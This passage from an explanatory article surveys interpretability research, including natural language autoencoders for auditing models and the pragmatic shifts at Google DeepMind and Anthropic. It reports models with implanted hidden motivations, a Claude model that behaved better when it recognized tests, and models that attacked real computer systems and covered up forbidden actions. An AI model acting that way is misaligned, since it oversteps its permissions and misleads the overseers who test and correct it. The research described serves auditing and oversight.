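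The new method in that announcement, the *natural language autoencoder*, is meant to work without the training data. It consists of two copies of a language model. One turns an activation into a written explanation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the explanation alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the explanation has to contain the information needed to reconstruct the activation.

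An auditor with this tool but no access to the training data uncovered the hidden motivation of a similar Claude 3.5 Haiku model in 12–15% of attempts, compared with under 3% without the tool, even when other interpretability tools were available. Most attempts still failed, although researchers had deliberately given the model a fault to find. The tool's explanations can also be wrong. One described a phrase about a white jacket that wasn't in the text, and errors about a model's reasoning would be harder to catch than errors about its input.

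Anthropic gives two reasons for wanting to work without the training data. The examples responsible for a fault may be extremely rare, or no specific examples may be responsible. But the two approaches can also be used together. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and written explanations of its activations helped researchers find the training data that caused this.

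### Changes of direction at two laboratories

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had hoped to reverse-engineer networks almost completely. In December 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up this focus. It would instead work directly on safety problems and judge its progress by whether its methods succeed at concrete tasks.

Its main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's usual tests, apparently because it had become good at recognizing them. When researchers found a direction in its activations that distinguished being tested from ordinary use and subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They got this direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it worked better than the features from sparse autoencoders, which the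 field had spent years on.

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team and had earlier worked out how a network does modular addition, said more bluntly in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that ambitious reverse-engineering had been essentially useless for this problem. The written announcement says that near-complete reverse-engineering still feels "far out of reach". It mentions superposition across several layers and the persistent errors that sparse autoencoders make when they reconstruct activations. Networks also partly compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes these experiments hard to interpret. A model that uses tools over many rounds of conversation does much more than a single pass through its weights. The team thinks ambitious work should continue as one bet among several, judged by the same practical tests as everything else.

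Training is secondary in this plan. The team considers interpreting what a model learned during fine-tuning one of the field's successes, and values fine-tuning as a way to produce test models with known faults. It also accepts that better training data will often fix a problem without any interpretability. Nanda said that his team had been reading the transcripts from Gemini 3's reinforcement learning and had found a lot of strange behaviour. But one of the tasks the team suggests is to stop emergent misalignment without changing the training data, which means treating the data as fixed and working on the finished model.

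Other researchers still argue for the larger goal. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes a debate between this pragmatic approach and Leo Gao's case for fully understanding networks from the bottom up, and argues that each side is right about something important but also misses something.

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to understand a model's mechanisms fully, by breaking the model into interpretable components and describing how they interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that should help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

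One priority is monitoring a model's internal activity for misaligned intentions that it doesn't put into words. This has become more urgent because recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. Another priority is finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, such as when Claude and other models attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Lindsey notes that these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking", or on what in its situation prompted the decision. Finding such a cause in the finished model and its circumstances may not show which part of training made the model respond that way.

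The update also emphasizes training more than DeepMind's does. Alongside monitoring and investigation, the team is studying the basic science of how models generalize from their training. Lindsey says one reason interpretability is needed now is to anticipate how future training will shape a model's alignment. Attribution alone can't do this, because it starts from a model that is already trained.
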